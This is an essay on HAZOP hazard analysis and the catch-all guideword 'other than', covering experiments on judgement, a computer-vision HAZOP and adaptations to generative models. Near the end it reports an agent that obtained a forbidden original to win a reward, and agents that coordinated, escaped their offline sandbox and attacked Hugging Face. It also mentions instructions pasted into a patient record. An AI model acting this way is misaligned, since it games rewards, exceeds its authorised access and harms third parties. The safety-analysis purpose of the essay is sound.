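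If planners start with a low estimate for the rest of the world, they take longer to recognise that the hunter is probably outside the search area. Hill's updating rule can be used to calculate the delay, assuming that the search area is a single segment and that each complete search of it has a 50 per cent chance of finding the hunter if he is there. If the planners start with 20 per cent for the rest of the world, that figure rises to 33 per cent after one fruitless search and 50 per cent after two. If they start with 5 per cent, it takes five fruitless searches to pass 50 per cent.

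| Fruitless searches | Starting at 20% | Starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | 67% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 46% |
| 5 | 89% | 63% |

The planners' error at least shrinks as the search goes on. They know there is a person to find, so each failure to find him inside the area is evidence that he is outside it. A HAZOP team doesn't know whether there is a hazard to find. If it finds nothing under the named guidewords, the hazards may be in the catch-all, or the design may be safe. Like the planners, the investigators of Crawley's collapsed water tank knew there was something to find, because something had already gone wrong.

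Hill suggests that planners might consider the exits before they divide up the search area, or that half the team might do so while the other half works in the usual way. He is cautious because searchers often walk past a lost person, and a team too ready to look elsewhere could abandon the right area. He also wants studies of how accurate planners' estimates are before anyone changes the procedure.

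### Experts and the things they have never been shown

Knowledge of the subject helps. Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports an experiment with a pruned fault tree in which people who knew more about the domain were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still didn't adjust completely for the missing branches. Fox and Clemen found that partition dependence fell as knowledge rose, but that even leading experts in decision analysis, whose field includes eliciting probabilities from other people, were susceptible to it. Experience gave Hill's planners no obvious protection. The effect of unpacking appeared in 8 of the 16 more experienced planners and 3 of the 16 less experienced ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

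Expertise helps less in filling a catch-all category than it does elsewhere, and Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher in software reliability, has a plausible explanation. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) argues that experts are fairly good at finding errors in a design because they recognise the signs of a flaw, but an omission often has no sign. An engineer who judges a fault tree to be complete is probably comparing it with other trees, complete and incomplete, and with the omissions found in them. This works for the kinds of omission the engineer has met before.

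To develop this sort of judgement, Strigini says, a person needs to see a large and representative sample of problems, find out the correct answers, and have evidence that bears on them. HAZOP is poor at providing the correct answers. A leader may run a hundred studies and rarely hear what they missed, because most missed deviations don't occur for years, if ever. When one does cause an accident, the people who sat on the team may not hear about it.

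Strigini acknowledges that his choice of sources favours a pessimistic view of human judgement, and that small experiments may not generalise to particular experts. He treats these experiments as counterexamples to the idea that expert intuition is trustworthy by default. It seems right to treat the mechanics' results the same way.

### Coming up with the causes

In all of these experiments, people put numbers on categories that somebody else had supplied. Thinking of what belongs in a category is a different skill. Mehle (1982), in *Hypothesis Generation in an Automobile Malfunction Inference Task*, had experts and novices think aloud about what could be wrong with a car. Both groups produced incomplete sets of explanations and were overconfident that their sets were complete.

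People omit things even when they are the only authority on the subject. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list what they wanted from a decision, then showed them a longer list of possible objectives. People had left out nearly half of the objectives they then recognised as relevant to them, and they rated the omitted ones almost as important as the ones they had listed. This result is more worrying for HAZOP than the car tree, because it concerns items found rather than percentages, and the missing items weren't trivial. It also supports using checklists, which let people recognise items instead of having to recall them, whereas "other than" gives the team nothing to recognise.

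Prompts can help people think of more ideas. Dennis, Valacich and colleagues (1996), in *Process Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming*, found that groups had more ideas when they took a problem in parts than when they took it all at once. This supports HAZOP's practice of asking about one element at a time. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2002), in *Cognitive Stimulation and Interference in Groups*, found that seeing ideas from many categories while generating their own led people to cover more categories, while seeing ideas from a few categories led them to produce more within those few. So a varied list of guidewords should widen a search, and a list with five words for quantity and one for everything else should mostly produce deviations of quantity.

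Examples can also narrow what people think of. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining Effects of Examples in a Creative Generation Task*, asked students to invent creatures for another planet. Some students first saw examples that all had four legs, antennae and a tail, and they drew these features more often than the other students did. Telling them to make their creatures as different as possible from the examples didn't remove the effect. In a similar result for memory, Slamecka (1968) found that people who had learned a list of words, and were given some of them as a reminder, recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who got no reminder.

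If a leader explains "other than flow" with the example of a wrong material, the team may therefore suggest several wrong materials and no wrong destinations. The published guides give such different examples of this phrase that the choice of guide could influence what a team finds.

### From estimates to worksheets

A HAZOP team doesn't normally put a percentage on "other than", so the bias in the car experiment has no direct counterpart on the worksheet. Its indirect counterpart is the decision to move on. A leader who closes the cell after two minutes is judging how much is left in it, and these experiments give some reason to think the leader will underestimate that, particularly if the team has just spent an hour on the causes of "no flow" and so, in support theory's terms, unpacked the alternative.

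The size of this error can't be used to predict how many of the hazards in a catch-all a HAZOP team would find. The earlier example of a plant with 100 hazards assumed that a team would find 30 per cent of them. People who saw the first pruned tree also gave "all other problems" 30 per cent of its proper share, but the two figures measure different things, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't support the assumption. A person could think of every cause in a category and still underestimate how often they occur, or overestimate the frequency of a category whose causes they couldn't name.

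A HAZOP team also works differently from the mechanics, students and planners, who each gave their own estimates, usually in answer to one broad question. The team pools its knowledge and asks narrower questions. This should help, but experiments on individuals don't show how much.

A more direct experiment would use the logic of the pruned tree. Researchers could give comparable teams the same drawings, remove "reverse" or "as well as" from half the teams' guidewords, and count how many of the deviations those guidewords usually prompt appear under "other than" instead. If most did, the catch-all would be working, at least for deviations that engineers already know how to name.

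## What do hazard studies find, and what do they miss?

A team that applies the guidewords in full can identify hundreds of hazards, many of which can be shown to be real. There is much less evidence about which hazards such a study misses. When a study misses one, it is often hard to tell whether the guidewords, the parameters or the team were at fault. The guidewords can never be at fault under the residual reading of "other than", which covers every deviation the other guidewords leave out.

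### A HAZOP of computer vision

One unusually thorough application is *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) at the Austrian Institute of Technology. They wanted to know which situations make a computer misread an image. Nobody can test vision software on every possible input, since even a small greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹ possible versions, and nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that show a tree. They therefore set out to write an "exhaustive checklist" of difficult situations for judging whether a set of test images was good enough. They preferred HAZOP to FMEA and fault trees because it works when little is known about a system, and because they thought the guidewords offered inspiration that the other methods lacked.

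They modelled a vision system as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm to interpret. Anything that causes a loss of information along the way counts as a hazard. The model has seven parts, which they call locations: light sources, the medium, a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Each has its own parameters. The medium, for example, has transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties (such as polarisation) and particles.

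The team kept the seven basic guidewords and added ten for space and time, counting pairs such as "close" and "remote" as one.

| Added guideword | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Where else | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction |
| Spatial periodic | A light source projects a repeating pattern |
| Spatial aperiodic | An object's texture has a random pattern |
| Close / remote | Distant objects appear too small |
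| In front of / behind | One object completely hides another |
| Early / late | The camera's iris opens too early |
| Before / after | The flash fires after the exposure has ended |
| Faster / slower | An object moves faster than expected |
| Temporal periodic | A light flickers 50 times a second |
| Temporal aperiodic | A light source cuts out at random |

They define "where else" as "other than" for position and direction. They don't argue for it at length, but they probably wanted a separate guideword for this kind of substitution because an analyst who hears the catch-all "other than" may think only of a different kind of light. Light of exactly the right colour and brightness can still ruin an image if it comes from the wrong place.

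Crossing 17 words with 52 parameters gave 884 combinations, 520 of them from the ten added words. Zendel and colleagues warn that the time a HAZOP takes is proportional to the number of guidewords, and theirs took a year, including the meetings. At least three of the authors covered each location, with help from outside experts. The contributors worked in parallel, then compared and merged their results into 947 entries they considered unique and meaningful. The total exceeds 884 because one combination can have several meanings, though some combinations may have none.

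The paper doesn't report how many of the 947 each contributor found alone, which would have shown how much the result depended on who was looking.

### What the added words produced

The team published the full list, and in a copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, about half the rows for the first five locations, which exclude the electronics and the algorithm, are under the ten added words. A hand count gives 560 rows for those words and 559 for the seven basic ones, or 1,119 in total. Rows are a rough unit, since some are blank, some repeat the row above and many only refer to another row, so they don't match the 947 entries.

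The two "periodic" guidewords show how an added guideword can help a team find hazards. In the earlier hose example, a team could describe pressure swings within the permitted range only by adding a characteristic such as frequency. With "temporal periodic", the team considers repeated changes in every parameter, without anyone having to think of frequency first. Applied to the intensity of a light, it leads to a flicker that is out of step with the camera's exposures, so the same scene looks brighter in one image than in the next. "Spatial periodic", applied to the positions of objects, leads to rows of identical things. Stereo vision software estimates distance by matching points between two images, and it can match the wrong points in a regular row.

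"Where else" has 45 rows, and its results are mixed. For the optics, it identified a lens housing that lets light in from the side, and colour fringes caused by a lens sending different wavelengths to different places. For the same spectrum parameter, "other than" produced a lens that absorbs some wavelengths and re-emits them as others. Colour fringing is the more common fault, so the specific word did better here than the general one. In other cases the two words overlap. A beam that points in the wrong direction appears under both, and the "where else" entry for the camera's viewing orientation is just "See Other than".

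Colour fringing also appears under "less" for the number of lenses and under "part of" for the aperture. Overexposure appears in more than fifteen cells. Removing one guideword would therefore remove fewer hazards from the checklist than its row count suggests. Crawley's argument that overlap gives a team a second chance to spot a hazard seems to apply here, with the same reservation about independence.

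The analysts also found hazards by interpreting the guidewords loosely. The checklist has entries for "no orientation", which a strict team would cross out because a camera always has some orientation. The analysts also read "no" as "not known", and if the camera's orientation is unknown, the software will miscalculate where everything is. They applied "more" to an object's orientation, which has no natural scale, by reading it as "more unusual". "Reverse", which IEC calls normally irrelevant to programmable systems, has 38 rows, including one in which the camera captures its own reflection and the software mistakes it for another object.

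Some entries seem to owe a good deal to the guidewords. Applying "less" to the transparency of the medium gives fog, which anyone asked what makes vision difficult would mention. Applying "more" gives air that is clearer than expected, where stronger contrast may stop the software from matching the image to what it has learned. An expert could have thought of this unaided, but here the guideword prompted someone to consider it.

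### What "other than" contributed

Zendel and colleagues report what share of each word's combinations were meaningful, but not how many entries each word has. In the same hand count, "other than" has 63 rows (just under 6 per cent), compared with 118 for "more", and it has at least one row for 36 of the 42 parameters.

| Content of the "other than" rows | Rows |
|---|---|
| Only a reference to other guidewords, such as "See More, Less" | 12 |
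| Partly a reference to other guidewords | 12 |
| Content of their own | 39 |

The 39 rows in the last line describe 28 distinct deviations, because several rows often give different consequences of the same deviation. Roughly a third of the 28 name something specific, although another reader might count differently. In one, the software mistakes the camera's movement for the movement of an object, and in another, a broken lens makes parts of the scene appear multiple times. In another, the camera's optical centre isn't where the software assumes, so the housing may hit something as it turns. The rest mostly restate the guideword, as in "Object has different colour(s) than expected".

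"Other than" was worth including in this study, though it wasn't especially productive. About a fifth of its rows lead only to deviations that other guidewords already cover, which is to be expected for parameters with a natural scale, such as size.

A single catch-all row can cover a wide range of hazards. One of the 63 rows reads "Other objs.than expected", with the consequence that the scene contains unusual objects and the risk that the software misinterprets them. For a car's camera, that row would include a sofa in the road, a horse on a trailer and anything else that nobody had thought to prepare for. A field of view that is wider than expected has eight rows. The analysts wrote more rows for deviations they had more to say about, and they could say a lot about lenses because they knew how lenses work.

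The checklist also marks four cells in these locations as "MISSING", one of them for "where else". This is more candid than most worksheets.

### Are the hazards real?

To test the checklist, six vision experts chose the entries that apply to stereo vision. They rejected 552 as irrelevant and set aside 106 that nobody could verify from images alone, which left 289. They then looked for each of these in three well-known sets of test images: two versions of Middlebury (indoor scenes) and KITTI (roads).

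| Test images | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Most of the hazards they found involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture, or one object hiding another. A vision researcher could probably have listed these without any guidewords. Each of the three sets contained few of the effects caused by interacting light sources, the medium, or the sensor. These gaps correspond to locations in the model rather than to guidewords, which suggests that dividing the system into stages helped the search at least as much as the choice of guidewords.

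The experts also outlined the areas where hazards appeared and ran six stereo vision algorithms on the images. They counted a pixel as wrong if its estimated disparity (the shift between the two images, from which software works out distance) was off by more than two pixels. In all 18 comparisons (six algorithms on three sets of images), the error rate in the outlined areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate in the images as a whole. Boxes of the same size placed at random had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference. The KITTI results were erratic, partly because the true distances were available for less than half of the pixels.

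This is better evidence than most hazard studies offer. It shows that the listed hazards the experts could find in the images make vision software fail. But it cannot reveal hazards missing from the list. It also doesn't show that the guidewords produced the entries, because no second group of experts drew up a list without them. The claim that the guidewords led analysts to interpretations they would otherwise have struggled to find is based on the analysts' own impression.

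A test for missing hazards would instead start with the algorithms' failures and check whether the list had an entry that explained each one. The existing data aren't quite sufficient for this, because the experts only had to mark each hazard once in each set of images, so an unmarked failure might be another instance of a listed hazard. The catch-all entries would also be a problem. In one, the software may completely misinterpret the scene if objects' relative positions are "Other than expected". That could explain almost any failure, so a checker who accepted it would find very few missing hazards.

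The same problem affects the percentages. The researchers propose measuring the completeness of a set of images by the share of relevant hazards it contains. KITTI's 26 per cent is a share of 289 hazards. If the true number were, say, 400, KITTI's share would be 19 per cent, and nothing in the method would reveal the error. The researchers evidently know this, because although they call the checklist exhaustive, they also say it is "not considered final" and intend to add to it from tests and from systems in use.

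### Words, parameters or people?

An accident or a second study can show that a HAZOP missed something. To find out why, an investigator needs the list of parameters and the full worksheets. A study recorded by exception isn't enough, because it leaves out deviations the team considered but didn't think significant. If the worksheet has a cell for the right parameter and guideword but the team wrote nothing relevant in it, the search failed. If the parameter isn't on the list, the list was inadequate. The investigator can blame the guidewords only if the parameter is on the list and no guideword describes what happened to it.

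Most of the misses described so far weren't due to a missing guideword.

| Hazard | Why a HAZOP could miss it |
|---|---|
| A riveted joint bursts below its rated pressure | No joints appear in the description of the tank |
| Water collects in a sloping vent line and blocks it | The guidewords can lead to it, but the team has to work out how |
| A safety valve sticks shut, then a relay welds closed | The team examines one cell at a time |
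| A ship's tank overflows because someone stops the pump late | Nobody applied "late", or read "more flow" as a total quantity |
| A message goes to the wrong receiver | The standard list has no "where else" |

These cases are too few and too mixed to support a percentage. Only the vent line case comes from a real accident, and Crawley doesn't report the results of any earlier study of that system.

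Only the last row suggests a fault in the guidewords, and even there the fault could equally lie with the parameters, since applying "other than" to destination would also cover the message. Attributing the fault to one or the other is partly a matter of convention.

On the residual reading, "other than" covers any deviation the other guidewords leave out, so investigators can never blame a missed hazard on the guidewords. They can only conclude that the team failed to search a cell or that a parameter was missing. A company that investigates its missed hazards this way will keep concluding that its teams should have tried harder. It will have no reason to improve the list of guidewords, even if the same sort of hazard turns up under "other than" every time. On the strict reading, an investigator can at least find that no guideword fitted.

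Comparisons between methods have a different weakness because they change too many things at once. STPA, whose claim to completeness rests on its division of control actions, uses different words from HAZOP, models the system differently and starts from a list of hazards. If STPA finds something that HAZOP missed, any of these differences could be the reason. In a what-if analysis, the team asks open questions without guidewords. If the team also doesn't divide the design into parts, a poor result could come from either omission. Pumfrey's trials of SHARD don't isolate the effect of the words either.

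### An ethical HAZOP without "other than"

*Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) adapts HAZOP to look for ethical hazards such as deception or loss of privacy. The adapted method, EHAZOP, omits the catch-all "other than" and uses eight guidewords: early, late, never, as well as, reverse, more, less and opposite. The team applies them to a system's functions and characteristics, including its physical design and degree of autonomy. They look for deviations from what the user expects, whatever the designers intended, because someone who believes that a system is biased may be harmed by that belief even if it is mistaken.

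Two guidewords in the ethical list, "reverse" and "opposite", mean nearly the same thing. The definition of "reverse" also refers to "the writer's assumed intent", which makes sense only in the companion method for discussing fiction. One of that method's thirteen guidewords, "different", is fairly close to "other than", but the paper doesn't explain why the ethical list has no equivalent.

Without a catch-all, some deviations don't clearly fit any of the eight words. Suppose a user asks a robot to remind her to take her pills, and it phones her daughter instead. On a strict reading, "never" covers the missing reminder but not the call. "As well as" doesn't fit because the reminder never came, and a call isn't the opposite of a reminder. A team would need to combine two words, as with the mixtures discussed earlier.

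Five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis took part in the first workshop. They studied Ari, an assistive robot that can move around, direct its gaze at people and respond through a touch screen. They ran out of time before covering all the words and characteristics, but the paper lists nine hazards they identified.

| Guideword | Hazards |
|---|---|
| More | Lack of privacy, lack of informed consent, dehumanisation, robot addiction, erosion of confidence |
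| Opposite, alone or applied to autonomy | Loss of trust, lack of respect for cultural diversity, lack of associative control, deception |

"Lack of associative control" means that the robot's response to an activity changes what the activity brings to mind for the user. Menon and Rainer describe this hazard and erosion of confidence as new because neither appears in BS 8611, a British standard that lists ethical hazards of robots. But a hazard can be missing from one standard and still be familiar to people who work on the subject.

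It's hard to see "lack of associative control" as the opposite of anything. The participants seem to have started from the guideword and followed the conversation from there. All five said that the discussion after the guidewords was the most useful part of the workshop, and the authors suggest that the facilitator should by then stop leading and just take notes. If the hazards emerged this way, the lack of a catch-all guideword may have done little harm, because nobody was trying to apply the guidewords strictly. But the guideword recorded beside a hazard would then be poor evidence of which deviations the team examined.

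The participants thought they would have missed several of the hazards without the method. People cannot easily judge this about themselves, and no comparison group discussed the same robot without guidewords. Five people with this range of expertise might have found the same nine hazards in an ordinary discussion. The participants' unanimity about the discussion is also weak evidence. Even if they had been a random sample of potential users, there would be about a one in twenty chance of all five holding a view that only 55 per cent of users shared.

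The authors describe the workshops as a proof of concept, with full validation to follow. The first workshop shows that a small, well-chosen group can have a productive conversation using a list without "other than". It can't show what the group missed or whether adding the phrase would have helped. It also provides little evidence about the words on the list, because the session was unfinished and most of the words were credited with no hazards. A second workshop, with school students, had taken place by the time the paper appeared, but the authors had not finished analysing it.

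## What changes when the system is a generative model?

A generative model produces text, images or code in response to a request. The standard guidewords cover some failures, such as a refusal, an omission or an action nobody asked for, but fluent, false statements mostly fall under "other than". Adding characteristics such as tone and confidence lets more specific guidewords cover some of these errors, but a characteristic as broad as truth becomes another catch-all.

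### Summarising a patient record

Suppose a hospital uses a generative language model to summarise the records of patients going home. The patient and the errors below are invented. One patient came in with an irregular heartbeat. Her doctors stopped her aspirin and then started apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, at 5 mg twice a day. Her kidney function is reduced, so she needs a blood test in a week, and she is allergic to penicillin. The model must write a summary of about 200 words for her family doctor, who will see her in ten days. It can also place orders in the hospital's computer system.

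The part under study is this one response.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No | The model refuses to write a summary, or returns a blank one | Alert a nurse if there is no summary when the patient leaves |
| More | The summary gives the dose as 10 mg, or runs to 900 words and buries the change of drugs | Compare doses with the prescription; limit the length |
| Less | The summary gives the dose as 2.5 mg, or is one line long | Compare doses with the prescription; set a minimum length |
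| As well as | The summary adds a diagnosis of diabetes, or the model orders a scan that nobody requested | Compare diagnoses with the record; remove the model's permission to place orders |
| Part of | The summary leaves out the penicillin allergy | Copy allergies straight from the record |
| Reverse | The summary tells the doctor to stop apixaban and restart aspirin | Compare the drug list with the prescription |
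| Other than | The summary describes another patient, or has a false statement in place of a true one | Check the patient's name; otherwise it depends on the statement |
| Early | The model writes the summary before the last test results arrive | Wait for the results |
| Late | The summary reaches the doctor after the appointment | Send it on the day the patient leaves |
| Before | The summary says that apixaban came before aspirin, so aspirin looks like the current drug | Compare the dates with the prescription |
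| After | The summary puts the blood test after the appointment at which the doctor needs the result | Compare the dates with the bookings |

Most of the guidewords work well here. "Reverse" helps the team find one of the most dangerous errors, because medical advice often has a definite opposite. "Part of" is useful, as it was with mixtures, because the team can read the record and list everything that might go missing.

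"Other than" is less helpful. A summary of the wrong patient is a complete substitution, and the hospital can catch it by checking the name. But a model can also write that the right patient's kidney function is normal when it isn't, in a grammatical sentence that has the right length and appears where a doctor would expect it. The team can make "other than" fit by treating the kidney result as a separate element, as with a mixture that is partly right, but they still won't know which false statements to look for. A long record may contain hundreds of facts, and a model can also make false statements about things the record never mentions.

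An agent, a model that takes actions such as running code, can reach the right result by the wrong method. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, submitted an exact copy and was rewarded. A team that studied only the finished library would have found no deviation. Applying "other than" to the agent's method covers this case and any other method the designers didn't intend.

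### Why the catch-all grows

Language models generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible strings of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but nobody could list the ones that are readable and wrong.

Having many possible wrong outputs doesn't by itself make a catch-all necessary. The pressure in a hose can take infinitely many wrong values, and "more" and "less" still cover them all. These guidewords also let the team study similar values together, because pressures of 3.2 and 3.3 bar have much the same consequences. Text has no comparable order, since sorting texts alphabetically or by length reveals little about how dangerous they are.

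Similar texts can also have very different consequences. "Continue aspirin" and "discontinue aspirin" differ by three letters. Changing a single token in a 100-token summary can produce about five million different texts. Checking one per second without a break would take 58 days, and would cover only the mistakes that are one token away from the correct text. Conversely, two good summaries can have hardly a phrase in common.

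A HAZOP team studies meanings rather than strings, and a single error can have millions of wordings, so the figure of 10⁴⁷⁰ greatly exaggerates the task. The team still has to sort the wrong meanings into groups that share causes or consequences. The guidewords provide these groups for pressure, but somebody has to invent most of them for text.

The design intent is also harder to state. The hospital's instructions specify the summary's length, reader and source. They probably don't tell the model to avoid sounding too reassuring, or to ignore instructions pasted into the record, because a human writer would already know to do this. These requirements are part of the design intent, but a team can't pair a guideword with an element that nobody has written down. A pump's flow can be checked against a target of 500 litres a minute, but doctors may disagree about whether leaving out an old knee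 operation is an omission or good summarising.

A general-purpose model poses a further problem because each request brings a new intent. Existing automated methods for assessing robots, for example, typically start with a fixed list of the robot's functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and look up the risks of each. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that this approach "fundamentally fails" when users' spoken or written instructions create the robot's behaviour as it goes along. A hospital that uses a model only for summaries can avoid much of this difficulty by studying that one task thoroughly, but a company that offers the same model to the public can't.

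For these reasons, a generative model may be closer to the earlier plant with 80 of its 100 hazards in the catch-all than to the one with 20. To know how close, we would have to count the hazards under each guideword, and we can't get that count from the number of possible strings.

### Do truth, scope, tone and confidence help?

A defender of the standard list can reply that the problem comes from treating a response as a single thing. Engineers apply guidewords to individual characteristics of a plant rather than to the whole plant, and they should treat a text the same way. If the team considers characteristics of the response such as truth, scope, tone and confidence separately, it can apply the named guidewords again.

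The table below tests this on six further errors in the patient summary.

| Error | Best pairing | Does it point to this error? |
|---|---|---|
| The summary presents a suspected chest infection as confirmed | More confidence | Yes |
| The blood test sounds optional | Less urgency in the tone | Yes |
| The summary recommends a new drug, though the task was only to summarise | More scope | Yes |
| The summary says that kidney function is normal | Less truth | No, it covers every false statement |
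| The summary says that the patient had a stroke, when it was her father who did | Less truth | No, it covers every false statement |
| The model obeys an instruction that someone has pasted into the record | None of the four | No |

The six errors are hand-picked, so a score of three out of six means little, but the reason for the difference applies beyond them. Confidence has a scale, so "more" and "less" lead to errors with different consequences. A doctor who reads a suspicion as a fact may prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, while one who reads "possible penicillin allergy" when the allergy is confirmed may risk prescribing penicillin. The guidewords work for scope because the team can say what is inside and outside the task.

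Truth has no such structure, because a statement can be false in any number of ways. "Less truth" groups them all together, as applying "no" to "conformity to the design intent" did earlier. The team has replaced "other than the intended text" with "not true", which is a little narrower but no easier to search.

The team could divide truth into narrower characteristics. If it adds "whose medical history", "other than" leads to the patient's relatives and to other patients, which is a short list. If it adds "source of instructions", "other than" leads to text in the record. Both are good characteristics, but, as with the ratio of ingredients in a vessel, a team would probably think of them only after seeing or hearing about this kind of error.

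This is still a partial success for the defender. Once somebody has noticed that models confuse patients with their relatives, every later study of medical summaries can include the relevant characteristic. The list of characteristics improves with experience, and it improves faster for a model that does one job than for one that accepts any request.

A medical summary can also be checked against the patient's record. Software or staff can flag any statement that the record doesn't support, without first listing the possible false statements. This would catch the claim about normal kidneys. It might miss the father's stroke, because the record does mention a stroke, and it wouldn't catch a summary whose statements are all true but whose tone is misleading. A model that answers general medical questions has no single record to check its answers against.

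### How published word lists deal with wrong content

The most direct adaptation of HAZOP's guidewords to machine learning, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022), predates the current generation of language models. Qi and colleagues studied an underwater robot that uses machine learning to find and enter a dock. They call the existing guidewords "unproven for use in ML applications", and expect most of them to apply but to miss some deviations. Their method, HILLS, examines the system at three levels: the whole robot, the process of developing its model, and the inside of the model.

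At the development level, they redefine "part of" as an incomplete structure, definition or setting, and make "less" and "more" refer to the amount of data. They then add five guidewords for the two lower levels:

- **Wrong:** a setting or data value is wrong.
- **Invalid:** a data value or flow is invalid, and may conflict with other components.
- **Incomplete:** a data value is incomplete.
- **Perturbed:** an outside attacker has altered the data.
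- **Incapable:** nobody can label part of the data.

"Perturbed" and "incapable" point to particular problems in machine learning. "Wrong" is much broader, and it covers 11 of the 20 rows in the extracts the paper prints for the two lower levels, with deviations such as "wrong label", "wrong setting" and "wrong extracting". The causes listed beside them are often specific, such as a learning rate that is too high, because the analysts knew how these networks fail. The extracts also use "attacked" and "imprecise", which are not on the list of new guidewords, so the analysts evidently needed more words than they had defined.

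Qi and colleagues say that HILLS "aims to exhaustively cover all potential hazards", but they don't claim that it does. Their advice that analysts can skip the inside of the model "when all hazards are found and mitigated at other levels" is more questionable, because analysts can't know when they have reached that point. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing guidewords is quite subjective, and that experts may reach the same cause through different words.

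When a robot looks for a dock, its estimate of the dock's position can be too far left or too far away, so a team could replace "wrong localisation" with "more" and "less" for each direction. The team can't do this for a false sentence from a language model.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among risk-management strategies for systems built on large language models (LLMs). The more detailed analyses described below use categories from STPA, the control-based method, instead of HAZOP's guidewords.

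One reason may be that applications built on language models often send commands to other software, which suits a method that studies commands. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) examines whether each control action in such an application could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Five of these six terms describe whether or when an action happens, so "incorrect" has to cover everything about its content. The paper argues that hazard analysis can anticipate "a wide range of harms", but doesn't claim that it can find them all. It also warns that traditional methods are limited by the system boundaries analysts set in advance.

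*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the four standard types of unsafe control action to the deployment of an agent inside an AI company. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.) The category "provided" again covers many kinds of problems. One entry concerns a request for human review that the system sends correctly but that comes back with the wrong verdict. An analyst who read "provided" literally might have missed this problem, because the request itself was fine.

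Mylius argues that a safety case built on STPA can "build confidence that the safety case has not missed any causal factors". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. His claim is plausible for causes of the hazards the analysts have listed. But those hazards come from threat modelling, which happens before the analysts apply the four categories, so the confidence doesn't extend to hazards the threat modelling missed. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found the causes in his analysis.

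*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four types to a hazard-analysis tool that itself uses a language model, and lists hazards that it says classical STPA never raises. Any of these that involve a bad output would still fit under "provided", so the objection to STPA in those cases can only be that the category doesn't prompt analysts to think of them.

| Analysis | Words or categories | Broadest category | Claim about completeness |
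|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | "Part of", "less" and "more" redefined; "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable" added | Wrong | Aims to cover all potential hazards |
| *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* | Absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged, stopped early | Incorrect | Anticipates a wide range of harms |
| Mylius | STPA's four types | Provided | Builds confidence that no causes are missing |
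| *Who Analyses the Analyser?* | STPA's four types | Provided | Says that classical STPA leaves some hazards unraised |

All four have dropped the phrase "other than", but each has a category that does much of the same job.

### Agents outside their authorised scope

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations acted well outside their authorised scope. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

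The most obvious HAZOP cell for this event is "other than" applied to the agent's target, meaning that the agent acts on a system other than the one assigned to it. A team could have written that entry in a minute. According to OpenAI's technical report, the existing controls were meant to address risks that included unauthorised network activity and connections to prohibited destinations, so the designers had already thought of something close to this deviation. The team would probably have listed those controls as the safeguard and moved on.

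A team that applied "as well as" to the agent's work might have considered that agents would also communicate, but this depends on how the team divides the system. If it treats each agent's task as a separate part, and the design shows no connection between the tasks, the drawing has no line there for the team to apply a guideword to. Pumfrey had the same problem when a design notation left out some of the data flows.

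It might have been more productive to apply "no" to the solution, which raises the question of what an agent does when its task can't be solved. The evaluation's creators had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. "No solution" is a specific condition with its own remedy, such as giving the agent an acceptable way to stop.

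But a team would connect this cell to the incident only if someone on it knew how agents behave when they are stuck. Otherwise, the team could write "the agent fails the task and scores zero", which sounds harmless. Some of this knowledge was already available. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that a METR report in May 2026 had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from test environments. In late May, an internal OpenAI team also saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it wasn't allowed. In late June, OpenAI staff investigated related activity and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

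People at OpenAI had therefore observed smaller versions of the deviation before the July evaluation started, but they seem to have lacked a shared understanding of where it could lead. A HAZOP team has to work out the consequences of each deviation, so a HAZOP might have helped here if the team had included the people who had seen the earlier activity, though the guidewords would have contributed little.

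OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of unexpected coordination between agents, unknown vulnerabilities in supporting software and indirect routes to the internet. It warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately", as they are when a HAZOP team examines one cell at a time.

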